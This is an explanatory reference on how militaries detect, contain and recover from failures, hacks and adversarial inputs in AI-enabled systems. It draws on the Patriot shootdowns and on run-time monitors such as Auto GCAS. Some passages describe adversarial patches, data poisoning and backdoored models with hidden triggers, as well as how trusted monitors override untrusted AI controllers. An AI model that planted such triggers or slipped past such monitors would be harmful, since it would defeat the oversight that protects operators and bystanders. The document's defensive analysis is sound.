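# How militaries respond when an AI system fails, is hacked or is fed manipulated images

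## What can fail in a military AI system, and what a response must do

An AI-enabled military system is a weapon, vehicle or decision aid in which learned software does part of the sensing, judging or acting. To build this software, engineers collect a large set of examples, such as aerial photographs with the trucks marked, instead of writing the rules by hand. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside a program, called a model, until its output matches the marks. Armed forces use such models to find vehicles in video, fly drones, draft plans of attack and, in some weapons, select targets.

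Military AI systems fail in all the ways that older equipment does, and in some new ones. A model can fail in weather that its training examples didn't include. An enemy can break into the computers that run the model, or fool it by painting something on the roof of a truck. Whoever is using the system has to notice the failure, continue the work by other means, stop the damage from spreading and eventually decide whether to trust the system again.

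The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, sets the department's policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Autonomous systems, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive's glossary defines failure as "an actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or a system's inability to perform as intended or designed. The causes it lists include human error, malfunctions, coding mistakes, cyberattacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations.

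The word "perceived" means that the department counts it as a failure when a crew stops relying on equipment it believes has gone wrong, even if the equipment is fine. It also counts cases where working equipment reports an inflatable tank as a real one. This broad category makes sense for a commander, since a wrong report does the same harm whatever caused it, but the people who have to repair the system need to distinguish between the causes.

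### From the camera to the operator

An unarmed drone might film a road, find vehicles in the video and report them to an operator. Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not apply to this drone. But the drone has much the same parts as an armed one, and each part can fail or be attacked.

Failures can start at the camera. Fog and heavy rain distort its picture, dirt collects on the lens, and hardware breaks. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study of testing for the US Air Force, points out that even an update to a sensor's software can change the data that reach the model.

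An enemy can also attack the sensors. Jamming drowns out a signal, and spoofing replaces it with a false one. If an enemy jams the drone's satellite navigation, the drone has no position to attach to its reports, and the operator soon notices. Spoofing is harder to notice because the reports arrive as usual, but they place a real truck at the wrong crossroads.

A model can also fail because of an adversarial input, which is an image, object or signal made to cause it to err. An attacker might target the drone with an adversarial patch, a printed pattern on a truck's roof that makes the model miss the truck or call it something else. Unlike traditional camouflage, which hides things from people, the patch is designed to fool the model, and a person watching the same video may still recognize the truck. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the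 US standards agency NIST, lists civilian cases in which altered images sent autonomous vehicles into oncoming lanes and led software to classify stop signs as speed limit signs.

The model can also fail on a clear picture. The National Academies committee gives the example of a model whose training images include no freezing weather, which will be inaccurate in freezing weather. Engineers call this mismatch distribution shift, meaning that the data after deployment follow a different pattern from the training data. It is common in aerial images. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) list road networks, town layouts, vehicle types, lighting and camera angle among the differences between places that make a vehicle detector less accurate. When they added synthetic images suited to the new region, their detectors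 scored 4 to 23 per cent higher than detectors trained only on images from the old one, which gives a rough idea of how much the mismatch had reduced accuracy.

Some of these failures have simple causes. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) covers detectors that search for whatever object a user names in words. The models were trained on photographs taken at ground level, which show a car's wheels and a building's front, and neither is visible from straight above. One model scored 0.53 out of 1 on clean pictures centred on an object but 0.12 on pictures of densely packed objects, and rewording the request did not close the gap. Such a drop is also hard to diagnose, according to *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026), because the standard test collections mix so many differences between places that nobody can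 tell from them which one caused it.

An enemy can attack the drone's model before the drone flies by planting harmful examples in the data from which the model learns. This is called data poisoning. It may make the model worse in general, or give it a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, the model might find every truck in every test but ignore any truck that carries a certain mark. The National Academies committee considered it intractable to test for every possible trigger. An enemy also gets a new chance to plant a backdoor each time developers retrain the model on data from the field.

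The drone's reports then travel over a radio link and through several computers. Jamming can cut the link. An intruder on the computers can delete reports, invent them or replace the model itself. The committee judged that the most likely risks to an AI component come through ordinary cyber access. It found that much of the research on attacking models assumes unrestricted access to the model, which the usual protections on Air Force systems would make hard to get. But it did not dismiss those attacks entirely, because an attack developed against one model may work on another.

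The system's output finally reaches an operator, who sees a box drawn around a grey shape with a number beside it. The operator can catch the system's error, and Ukrainian drone companies told Military Times that they always leave the final decision to strike to a human operator. But an operator can also act on the error. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts how a US Patriot missile crew, believing it was defending itself, fired on what the system had identified as an incoming missile and killed the two crew members of a British jet.

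The number beside the box is the model's confidence, which misleads people because it does not measure what they suppose. A simple image classifier computes a raw score z for each of its labels, then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100, usually with the formula p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j) for label i. Suppose the labels are truck, car and bare ground, and a haystack with a truck-like shadow gets raw scores of 5, 2 and 1. The formula gives "truck" about 94 per cent. There was no label for haystacks, so the 94 per cent only means that the picture fits "truck" much better than the other two labels. Adding a label for "something else" helps less than one might hope, because the model has to learn that label from examples too.

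An experimental US Air Force target recognition program performed well in perfect conditions, but its performance fell sharply after a subtle change, according to Defense One's 2021 article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson said, "It was confidently wrong." The program is old by the field's standards, but the aerial studies of 2025 and 2026 show that a change of scene can still cause large drops in performance.

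### Three kinds of trouble

Suppose a drone detects no vehicles on a road that carried dozens the day before. The road may be empty. If it isn't, the cause is an internal fault, a cyberattack or an adversarial input, and these can look identical on the operator's screen.

An internal fault is a failure that no enemy caused, such as a dirty lens, a bug, or a model that performs poorly in new terrain. Engineers can often trace it from the pattern of errors, which may start after an update or come and go with the weather, but a slow decline can go unnoticed for a long time. A restart fixes some software faults. Other faults need a new part, retraining, or a rollback to an earlier version believed to be sound. People trust the system again when it passes its tests under the conditions that made it fail.

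After a cyberattack, passing the tests is much weaker evidence that the system is sound, because a careful intruder may let it perform normally until a critical moment. With luck, the defenders will notice an unexplained login or a model file that has changed since the last inspection. Restarting the system does not invalidate a stolen password, so they have to shut the intruder out, and then compare the model, its data and its software with copies that the intruder could not have touched.

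An adversarial input, such as a pattern on a truck's roof that makes the model miss the truck, can cause errors even when the camera works, nobody has broken into the system and the model runs as trained. Operators may notice that the errors follow particular vehicles, or that radar finds trucks where the model finds none. Restarting the system doesn't help, because the pattern is still on the roof. Operators need a second source of evidence before they can trust the output again, and retraining the model on examples of the attack may help later. The National Academies committee was not very hopeful about retraining. It found that defences designed for known attacks do not work against novel ones, and that making a model more resistant to attack often reduces its performance.

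Poisoning is an attack, but the damage is in the model itself, so restarting the system reloads the poisoned model. A rollback helps only if the earlier version predates the poisoning.

Specialists do not all divide the subject this way. The committee's term "AI corruption" covers both deliberate and accidental causes, such as sabotage and fog, while the guide by Vassilev and colleagues covers only attacks, not ordinary design flaws. Separating attacks from faults is useful when deciding what to do next, because a defender who mistakes an attack for a fault will restart the machine, see that it appears to work normally, and return it to service.

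### Five stages of a response

A response usually has to begin before anyone knows what kind of problem it is. Dividing each response into five stages (detect, fall back, contain, recover and investigate) makes it possible to compare cases. The order is this reference's own, not a military manual's, and the stages overlap in practice.

Detection can come from software or from people. One software method compares incoming images with the training images and raises an alarm when the two diverge. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) uses a search-and-rescue drone as its example. The check may have to run quickly on a small onboard computer, so the study measures how fast the detectors are as well as how much they catch. Detection is difficult because models, in the National Academies committee's phrase, "do not know what they do not know".

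A run-time monitor is a cruder safeguard. This simple, trusted software watches a complex controller and overrides it at a set limit, without identifying the cause. People can also detect failures well if the AI's task is narrow enough that they know roughly what the answer should look like. Cropsey, an Air Force leader, makes that case in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, treating restricted uses of AI as a kind of safety net.

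Falling back, which engineers call failover, means handing the job to a backup, either a machine or a person. The drone could stop labelling vehicles but keep sending plain video. This is graceful degradation, in which a system gives up functions step by step instead of all at once. It only works if the operator can still find vehicles by eye. *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts*, an article on AI security in armed forces, cites research in which people lost skill at a task that AI frequently did for them, so the operator's ability to spot vehicles may decline while the AI is working well.

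Containment keeps a fault or an attacker from reaching other systems or causing further harm. The National Academies committee described dividing networks into segments, so that corruption in one segment stays there, and keeping training data apart from operational networks. These barriers slow updates because they also hold back fresh data from the field. For the drone, containment also means finding the false reports it has already sent and removing them from everyone's maps.

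Recovery can take much longer than the repair. Wood and Hamilton (2026) point out in *Winning by the Rules* that a small change to a dataset or a training process can shift a model's behaviour in significant and obscure ways, so a retrained model needs testing almost as if it were new. They add that the testing can take longer than a developer needs to build the next version. A unit could therefore wait for approval of a fix that is already out of date.

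Investigation means finding the cause and sharing it with people who can use it, including other units with the same model and the red team, which is authorized to attack a system to find its weaknesses. It comes last in the list but has to start early, because a restart, which may be the quickest way to return the system to service, can wipe the memory that would have shown what happened.

### When switching off is dangerous

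Turning off a machine that nobody trusts is usually right for a factory robot, but an air defence unit that stops firing leaves the people it protects exposed to attack. They may be worse off than they were with a system that sometimes errs.

The Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. To minimise failure, in its definition, is to reduce the probability and consequences of such engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, not to drive the risk as low as possible "by never engaging targets". That is reasonable, but "acceptable" leaves a great deal to judgement, and anyone who wants to keep using a doubtful weapon can argue that the mission requires it.

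Designers therefore choose a safe state in advance, which the system should enter when people can no longer trust it. What counts as safe depends on the system, as the table shows. The entry for the autonomous weapon system follows Directive 3000.09. The entry for the planning aid draws on an Air Force experiment reported in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). In that experiment, AI generated attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but some of its plans were wrong. The other entries are illustrations.

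| System | Safe state | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that reports vehicles | Stop labelling, keep sending video | The operator searches by eye, more slowly |
| Drone that has lost contact with its operator | Loiter or fly home | Fuel, time and the mission |
| Uncrewed ground vehicle | Stop | It may block a road or fall into enemy hands |
| Air defence unit | Hold fire | The people it protects are exposed |
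| Autonomous weapon system during an engagement | End the engagement or ask the operator | The target may escape, and asking needs a working link |
| AI planning aid | Staff write the plans themselves | The speed advantage, about 400-fold in the experiment that Breaking Defense covered |

The harm a response does also depends on when it happens. Restarting an air defence unit on a quiet night does very little harm, but restarting it during a raid could be the worst thing the crew does. The planning aid is an easier case than air defence, where a crew may have only seconds to take over. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that a human would have to check the AI's plans for the foreseeable future, so the people who would take over from the AI are already involved.

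## Patriot missile failures in 1991 and 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. The versions used in 1991 and 2003 were rule-based automation rather than machine learning. Engineers wrote their rules by hand, including the rules for deciding whether an object on the radar was an aircraft or a missile. These versions could already select a target and fire without a person triggering each shot. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists the Patriot among several weapons that have had this ability for decades. The Patriot is a useful case because governments published unusually detailed accounts of its failures.

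A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station for the crew and eight launchers. John Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist who began studying the system in the late 1970s, describes its two firing modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the software recommends a shot and the crew has to authorize it. In automatic mode, the software fires unless the crew stops it.

### The clock error at Dhahran

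On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot unit called Alpha Battery was guarding the Dhahran air base but never fired at the Scud. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, traces the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

When the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would appear next and searched only that part of the sky, known as the range gate. If it found an object there, it treated the object as a confirmed Scud. The prediction depended on the missile's velocity and the time of the last detection, so a timing error moved the gate away from the missile.

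The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To convert the count into seconds, the computer in effect had to multiply it by 0.1. But one tenth has no exact finite form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. It dropped the remaining digits. GAO's figures imply an error of about 0.000000095 seconds for each tenth of a second, which adds up over 100 hours:

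100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 = 3,600,000 ticks

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 seconds ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels hundreds of metres in that time. GAO calculated how far the range gate would shift:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

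The distances are based on a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second, which would make the final shift about 575 metres but would not change the conclusion. Army officials told GAO that a Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent, which happened after about 20 hours, and Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

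Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, so a restart every few hours would have prevented the problem. Two weeks before the attack, the software's maintainers had the information they needed to recommend regular restarts.

That information came from Israel, whose commanders used portable data recorders. US commanders had the recorders too but chose not to use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. On 11 February the Army's Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. Since the shift grows in proportion to time, it would reach 50 per cent after 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours. Nobody at the office calculated this limit. Officials assumed other crews did not run their systems for eight hours at a stretch. The Army had designed the Patriot to move around Europe and operate for only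 a few hours in each place, but in Saudi Arabia the batteries mostly stayed put to guard fixed sites.

The office corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February it warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, without saying how long was too long. *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (The Seattle Times, 1991) describes Army documents showing that the new software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February. According to GAO, it arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging wartime transport.

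The vague warning mattered more than the delay in delivering the new software. Installing the software meant shutting a battery down for at least one to two hours, but a restart took less than two minutes and needed no delivery from the United States. Six batteries protected Dhahran's airfields and ports, so commanders could perhaps have restarted them one at a time. An instruction to restart every eight hours would have contained the fault until the permanent fix arrived.

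Nobody can be sure that an accurate clock would have saved the soldiers. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews in detail the years-long dispute between the Army and its critics over how many Scuds the Patriot stopped. But the clock error took away any chance Alpha Battery had of intercepting the Scud. The Army later ran an endurance test to check whether long running times caused other problems.

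### Two friendly aircraft shot down in 2003

When the Patriot entered service in 1984, Army guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. Engineers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriots work lower, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are easier to make. But ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to work through each step, so crews switched to automatic mode against the Scuds in 1991. Hawley writes that the war left the Army too confident in the system. By 2002, official guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

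When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, they used Patriots to stop ballistic missiles. The Patriots had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry into its loss. As the pilot began to descend, the Tornado's flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no answer. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired,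 killing both men in the Tornado.

The inquiry found several problems that predated that minute. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, which the cockpit instruments may not have shown. The battery could send encrypted queries, but it lacked the codes for the simpler unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had to reach headquarters through another battery's radio, and the crew couldn't see the wider airspace.

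The Army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The US investigation was less critical of the crew than the British inquiry. It found that they had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the existing rules, and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry also found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but it found those rules too weak to protect friendly aircraft.

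Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery, thinking it was an enemy's. Nobody was hurt. Pilots already feared the Patriots. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy F/A-18 pilot, wrote in his last e-mail home that avoiding them was one of his top concerns. On 2 April a Patriot missile shot him down near Karbala, in central Iraq, and killed him.

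This time the software had detected a missile that did not exist, rather than mistaking an aircraft for one. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that when several Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". In Hawley's account, an officer at battalion headquarters saw such a track and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the place where the missile should have been, it switched on its seeker, which found White's jet.

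Brookings cites a different version from a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report, in which the system recommended firing and an operator approved without independently examining the information. The accounts differ on whether anyone knowingly approved the shot. In both, the human check failed to catch the false track.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the 2003 war. It judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft also made 41,000 flights, and the encrypted system for identifying friendly aircraft (IFF) performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises.

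Because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles, even a very accurate classifier would produce a troubling share of false alarms. If the software wrongly labeled one flight in 10,000 as a missile, 41,000 flights would produce about four false alarms. With nine real missiles, roughly three alarms in ten would then be friendly aircraft. The board described the Patriot's largely automatic procedures as suited to heavy missile attacks, but no such attacks occurred.

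### What a more manual mode cost

The coalition continued its air operations after the Tornado was lost. "We cannot afford a pause," Major General Daniel Leaf told CNN (PBS, 2003). To get a second look before any launch, commanders had the batteries put their launchers on standby, but they left the software in automatic mode.

This led to White's death. With the software in automatic mode, making the launchers ready also caused them to fire at whatever the software had classified as a missile. The officer who ordered the launchers made ready either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. A safeguard that commanders add during a war can fail because crews have never practised with it.

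After White's death, the Air Force, which controlled the Patriots' operations, barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission for each shot. That protected friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile often arrives before a battery can get permission. Hawley writes that the decision in effect removed the Patriot from combat. The coalition was lucky that there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down. Nobody therefore knows how much harm the restriction would have done, but the nine earlier engagements show the risk to troops on the ground.

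The Army later settled on a compromise. According to Brookings, its manual lets crews engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode. Against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, crews may use either mode and typically use automatic. This would help a friendly aircraft that the software recognizes as an aircraft, but it would have done less for the victims of 2003, because the software had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile and the ghost track a ballistic missile.

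The British changes addressed the missing identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, so they did not depend on a Patriot crew making a better decision in one minute. The head of Royal Air Force Strike Command recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado to show a cockpit warning whenever its IFF failed.

### Is a human supervisor a sufficient backup?

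The Defense Science Board's main answer to the shootdowns was to give operators more involvement and control. People often propose the same for AI-enabled weapons. This approach assumes that a person watching a machine will notice when it goes wrong and take over in time.

The main argument against relying on human approval is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. According to CSET, the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, and a person approved firing on a wrongly identified track. If that is right, requiring human approval did not prevent those errors. *The military's fabled 'human in the loop' for AI is dangerously misleading* (Military Times, 2026) gives a medical example. Operators of a radiation therapy machine saw so many meaningless error messages that they got used to pressing a key to continue, and one of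 them unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses.

Boredom makes this worse. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane asked the Army's researchers how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people who only monitor a system are slower to notice that something is wrong, and then need time to work out what is happening before they can act. In an unpublished 1992 paper, he had warned the Army about relying on automatic mode. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

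One reply is that the Army trained its crews badly and that better training and displays would fix much of the problem. CSET's comparison of the Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis, a similar system for ships, gives this some support. Aegis crews can turn on automation for separate tasks, such as querying aircraft in one area, whereas the Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all or nothing. CSET concludes that an organization can reduce automation bias through training and procedures, but accidents remain possible.

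Aegis has also had serious accidents. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The system's altitude readings correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. Ding traces part of the confusion to the display, which did not show whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling. Operators had to work this out during combat by comparing readings taken at different times. During development, an engineer who had served in the Vietnam War had argued unsuccessfully for a climb-or-descent indicator. A better display might well have helped, but over-reliance on the system was not the problem, since the crew's report contradicted its correct readings.

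Since 2003, the Army has started teaching Patriot crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training had not become much longer, and that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. In 2018 the manufacturer, Raytheon, showed a new display, which Defense News' *Raytheon's new Patriot missile software is more first-person shooter, less 'Pong'* (2018) described as the first new look in decades, though a modern look alone is not evidence of fewer mistakes.

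Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference in 2003, because they would still have had very little time and information. The British inquiry agreed about the lack of time, but thought that a crew with a view of the wider airspace would have been more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly, even without a working IFF. It seems to me that the most important point about human backups is that a supervisor who sees only the computer's conclusion has no way to tell when it is wrong, and training alone cannot fix this.

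Giving operators more time would also help. Larry Lewis, who wrote the Center for Naval Analyses report, argues for accepting more risk to machines so that operators can hold fire until they are sure. That works well for an uncrewed vehicle, but a Patriot has a crew beside it and troops behind it, and if the anti-radiation missile is real, waiting even a minute may get people killed. Too little trust in automation is also dangerous. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) lists operators' distrust of automated aids among the hazards of air defence, and Hawley accepts that a large missile attack could overwhelm people who insist on controlling each shot.

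Taking the machine out of the decision does not end friendly fire either. In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three US F-15Es, whose crews all survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that at least one fighter jet, not an automated missile battery, is suspected. A human supervisor is worth having, but is not a sufficient backup with only a minute to act and the same information as the software.

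### The same fault in many units

In *Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), the defence analyst Branko Ruzic argues that AI would make a shootdown like the Tornado's much worse. He writes that the 2003 failure lay in a single battery's identification system, but today every unit running the same AI model would repeat it. He imagines a model that labels an allied force's Soviet-era tank hostile with 89 per cent confidence because the tank matches enemy vehicles in the training data.

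The warning is reasonable, but the contrast with 2003 is overstated. Although the missing codes and communications equipment were particular to one battery, the overly broad missile criteria were generic ones programmed into the Patriot computer, and the ghost track that led to White's death came from interference between radars. The 1991 clock error shows even more clearly that military units shared software faults long before they had machine learning, since Israeli batteries had the same drift before Alpha Battery failed.

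When two batteries share a fault, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose each misidentifies a certain kind of friendly aircraft one time in 100. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same aircraft only one time in 10,000. If they run the same model on similar radar data, both could be wrong nearly one time in 100, and a commander who sees them agree will be more confident than he should be. The errors would not match perfectly, because the batteries would see the aircraft from different angles. A different kind of sensor, or a working IFF reply, would be a better check than another copy of the model.

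Learned models may also make a shared fault harder to find. Once engineers had the Israeli recordings, they could trace the Patriot's drift to a calculation and correct it. A model's mistake about allied vehicles might come from thousands of training images rather than one line of code that engineers could repair.

Sharing software also has an advantage that Ruzic's argument leaves out. A unit that discovers a fault can warn all the others, as the Israeli data could have been used to warn Dhahran. This only works if units record what their systems do and the warning specifies exactly what crews should change. Ruzic does propose tamper-proof logs, red teams that can block a model's deployment, and clear rules about which commanders may switch a model off.

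Switching off a shared model everywhere at once would stop the error from spreading, but it could leave every unit without its main defence, much as the Air Force's order did to the Patriots in April 2003. Ruzic therefore wants commanders to know in advance how their units would return to manual work. That may not be possible for defence against ballistic missiles, because the Army adopted automatic mode to deal with attacks too fast for people to handle.

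## Backup software that takes control from an AI pilot

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to question their software. A fighter pilot in a steep dive may have only a few seconds and may be unconscious, so the backup has to be another piece of software.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning his F-16 at nearly 9 g (nine times the force of gravity). *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. As the instructor called for the third time, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

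Auto GCAS is a well-documented example of a run-time monitor, which can overrule a more complex controller. It is conventional software, and the pilot it overrode was human, but test pilots now depend on a similar arrangement when machine-learning software flies a fighter jet.

### How the switch works

The arrangement has four parts. An untrusted controller flies the aircraft. It could be a person or a neural network too complex for anyone to check fully. A trusted backup can perform a simple manoeuvre, such as a climb. A monitor predicts what will happen next, and a switch decides which controller's commands reach the aircraft. In one common design, they repeat this cycle many times a second:

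1. The untrusted controller proposes a command, such as a turn.
2. The monitor predicts the aircraft's position, speed and direction a moment later if it carries out the command.
3. Starting from that prediction, the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre and checks whether it would end safely.
4. If it would, the switch lets the command through. If not, the switch puts the backup in control immediately.

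The simulation is necessary because an aircraft can be beyond rescue before anything has visibly gone wrong, and the switch has to act while the backup can still recover the aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't crashed yet but can no longer brake in time.

Engineers can define those recoverable states exactly. Let x be the aircraft's state, meaning its position, speed, direction and so on. Let A be the set of allowed states, such as all those above the ground. Let φ(t; x) be the state that the aircraft reaches t seconds after the backup takes over in state x. The recoverable set S is:

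S = { x : φ(t; x) is in A for every t ≥ 0 }

A state is recoverable if the backup can take over there and keep the aircraft within A, the set of allowed states, from then on. A computer cannot simulate the future forever, so designers choose a time limit T and a set B of states that the backup can maintain indefinitely, such as circling at a safe height. The monitor then checks that the backup would keep the aircraft within A until time T and bring it into B by then.

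An aircraft that starts in S will stay there. The switch accepts a command only if the next state is also in S. If it rejects the command, the aircraft is still in S, so the backup still works. This reasoning doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller chooses its commands, so it applies to both an unconscious pilot and a badly trained neural network. Engineers can also replace the network without verifying the backup again.

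The guarantee depends on the monitor having an accurate model of the aircraft. If battle damage stops a jet from climbing as the model predicts, the monitor will treat some unrecoverable states as recoverable. Hobbs and colleagues also caution that a monitor supplements the confidence engineers need in the main controller but does not replace it.

### A dive recovery in numbers

Suppose an aircraft is diving at 250 metres per second, 30 degrees below the horizontal, and the backup pulls up at 5 g. At the bottom of the dive, one of those five g only balances the aircraft's weight, which leaves four to bend its path upwards. The path is roughly an arc of a circle with radius r, where v is the speed, n is the pull in g, and g in the formula is 9.81 metres per second squared:

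r = v² / (g(n − 1)) = 250² / (9.81 × 4) ≈ 1,590 metres

Height lost in the pull-out = r(1 − cos 30°) ≈ 213 metres

Height lost in a one-second delay = 250 × sin 30° × 1 = 125 metres

The switch must therefore act above about 340 metres, plus a margin. The delay covers the time to detect the danger and roll the wings level. The required height depends heavily on the angle of the dive:

| Dive angle | Lost in the pull-out (metres) | Lost in a one-second delay (metres) | Lowest switching height, without margin (metres) |
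|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 54 | 65 | 119 |
| 30° | 213 | 125 | 338 |
| 60° | 796 | 217 | 1,013 |

A simple rule such as "take over at 340 metres" would act far too late in a 60-degree dive and much earlier than necessary in a 15-degree dive. The monitor therefore has to predict the aircraft's path as well as read its altitude.

The calculation assumes flat ground, constant speed and a pull that reaches 5 g instantly. It also assumes that gravity fully opposes the pull throughout, which is true only at the bottom. Correcting for this reduces the height lost in the pull-out from 213 to 210 metres in the 30-degree dive, and from 796 to 750 metres in the 60-degree dive. The delay matters more, since each extra half second adds another 62 metres to the height lost at 30 degrees.

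The formula's result is close to the height lost in a real recovery. EurAsian Times describes an F-22, another US fighter, whose ground collision system took control 4,520 feet above the sea, with the jet's nose 42 degrees down at 800 miles per hour. The jet came within 1,730 feet of the water, so it lost about 850 metres. The formula gives about 840 metres for a 5 g pull with no delay. The match may be partly luck, because the F-22 may not have pulled exactly 5 g.

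### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Auto GCAS uses the F-16's navigation data and a stored terrain map to continually predict the path the jet would follow if the recovery began immediately. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the Air Force tested the system, the recovery starts the instant that predicted path touches the terrain profile. The jet rolls upright and pulls about 5 g until it is clear of the ground.

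Starting the recovery earlier would give more margin, but fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. To find out how late the system could wait, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at different speeds and angles and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not bother pilots if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In the 30-degree dive above, the aircraft descends about 190 metres in 1.5 seconds, so the recovery should begin between about 340 and 525 metres.

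The designers of the collision avoidance system had three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues write that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot in a study of the system said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn it off. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, turn the system off or choose a mode with smaller safety buffers for low flying. The system also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull could cause a collision.

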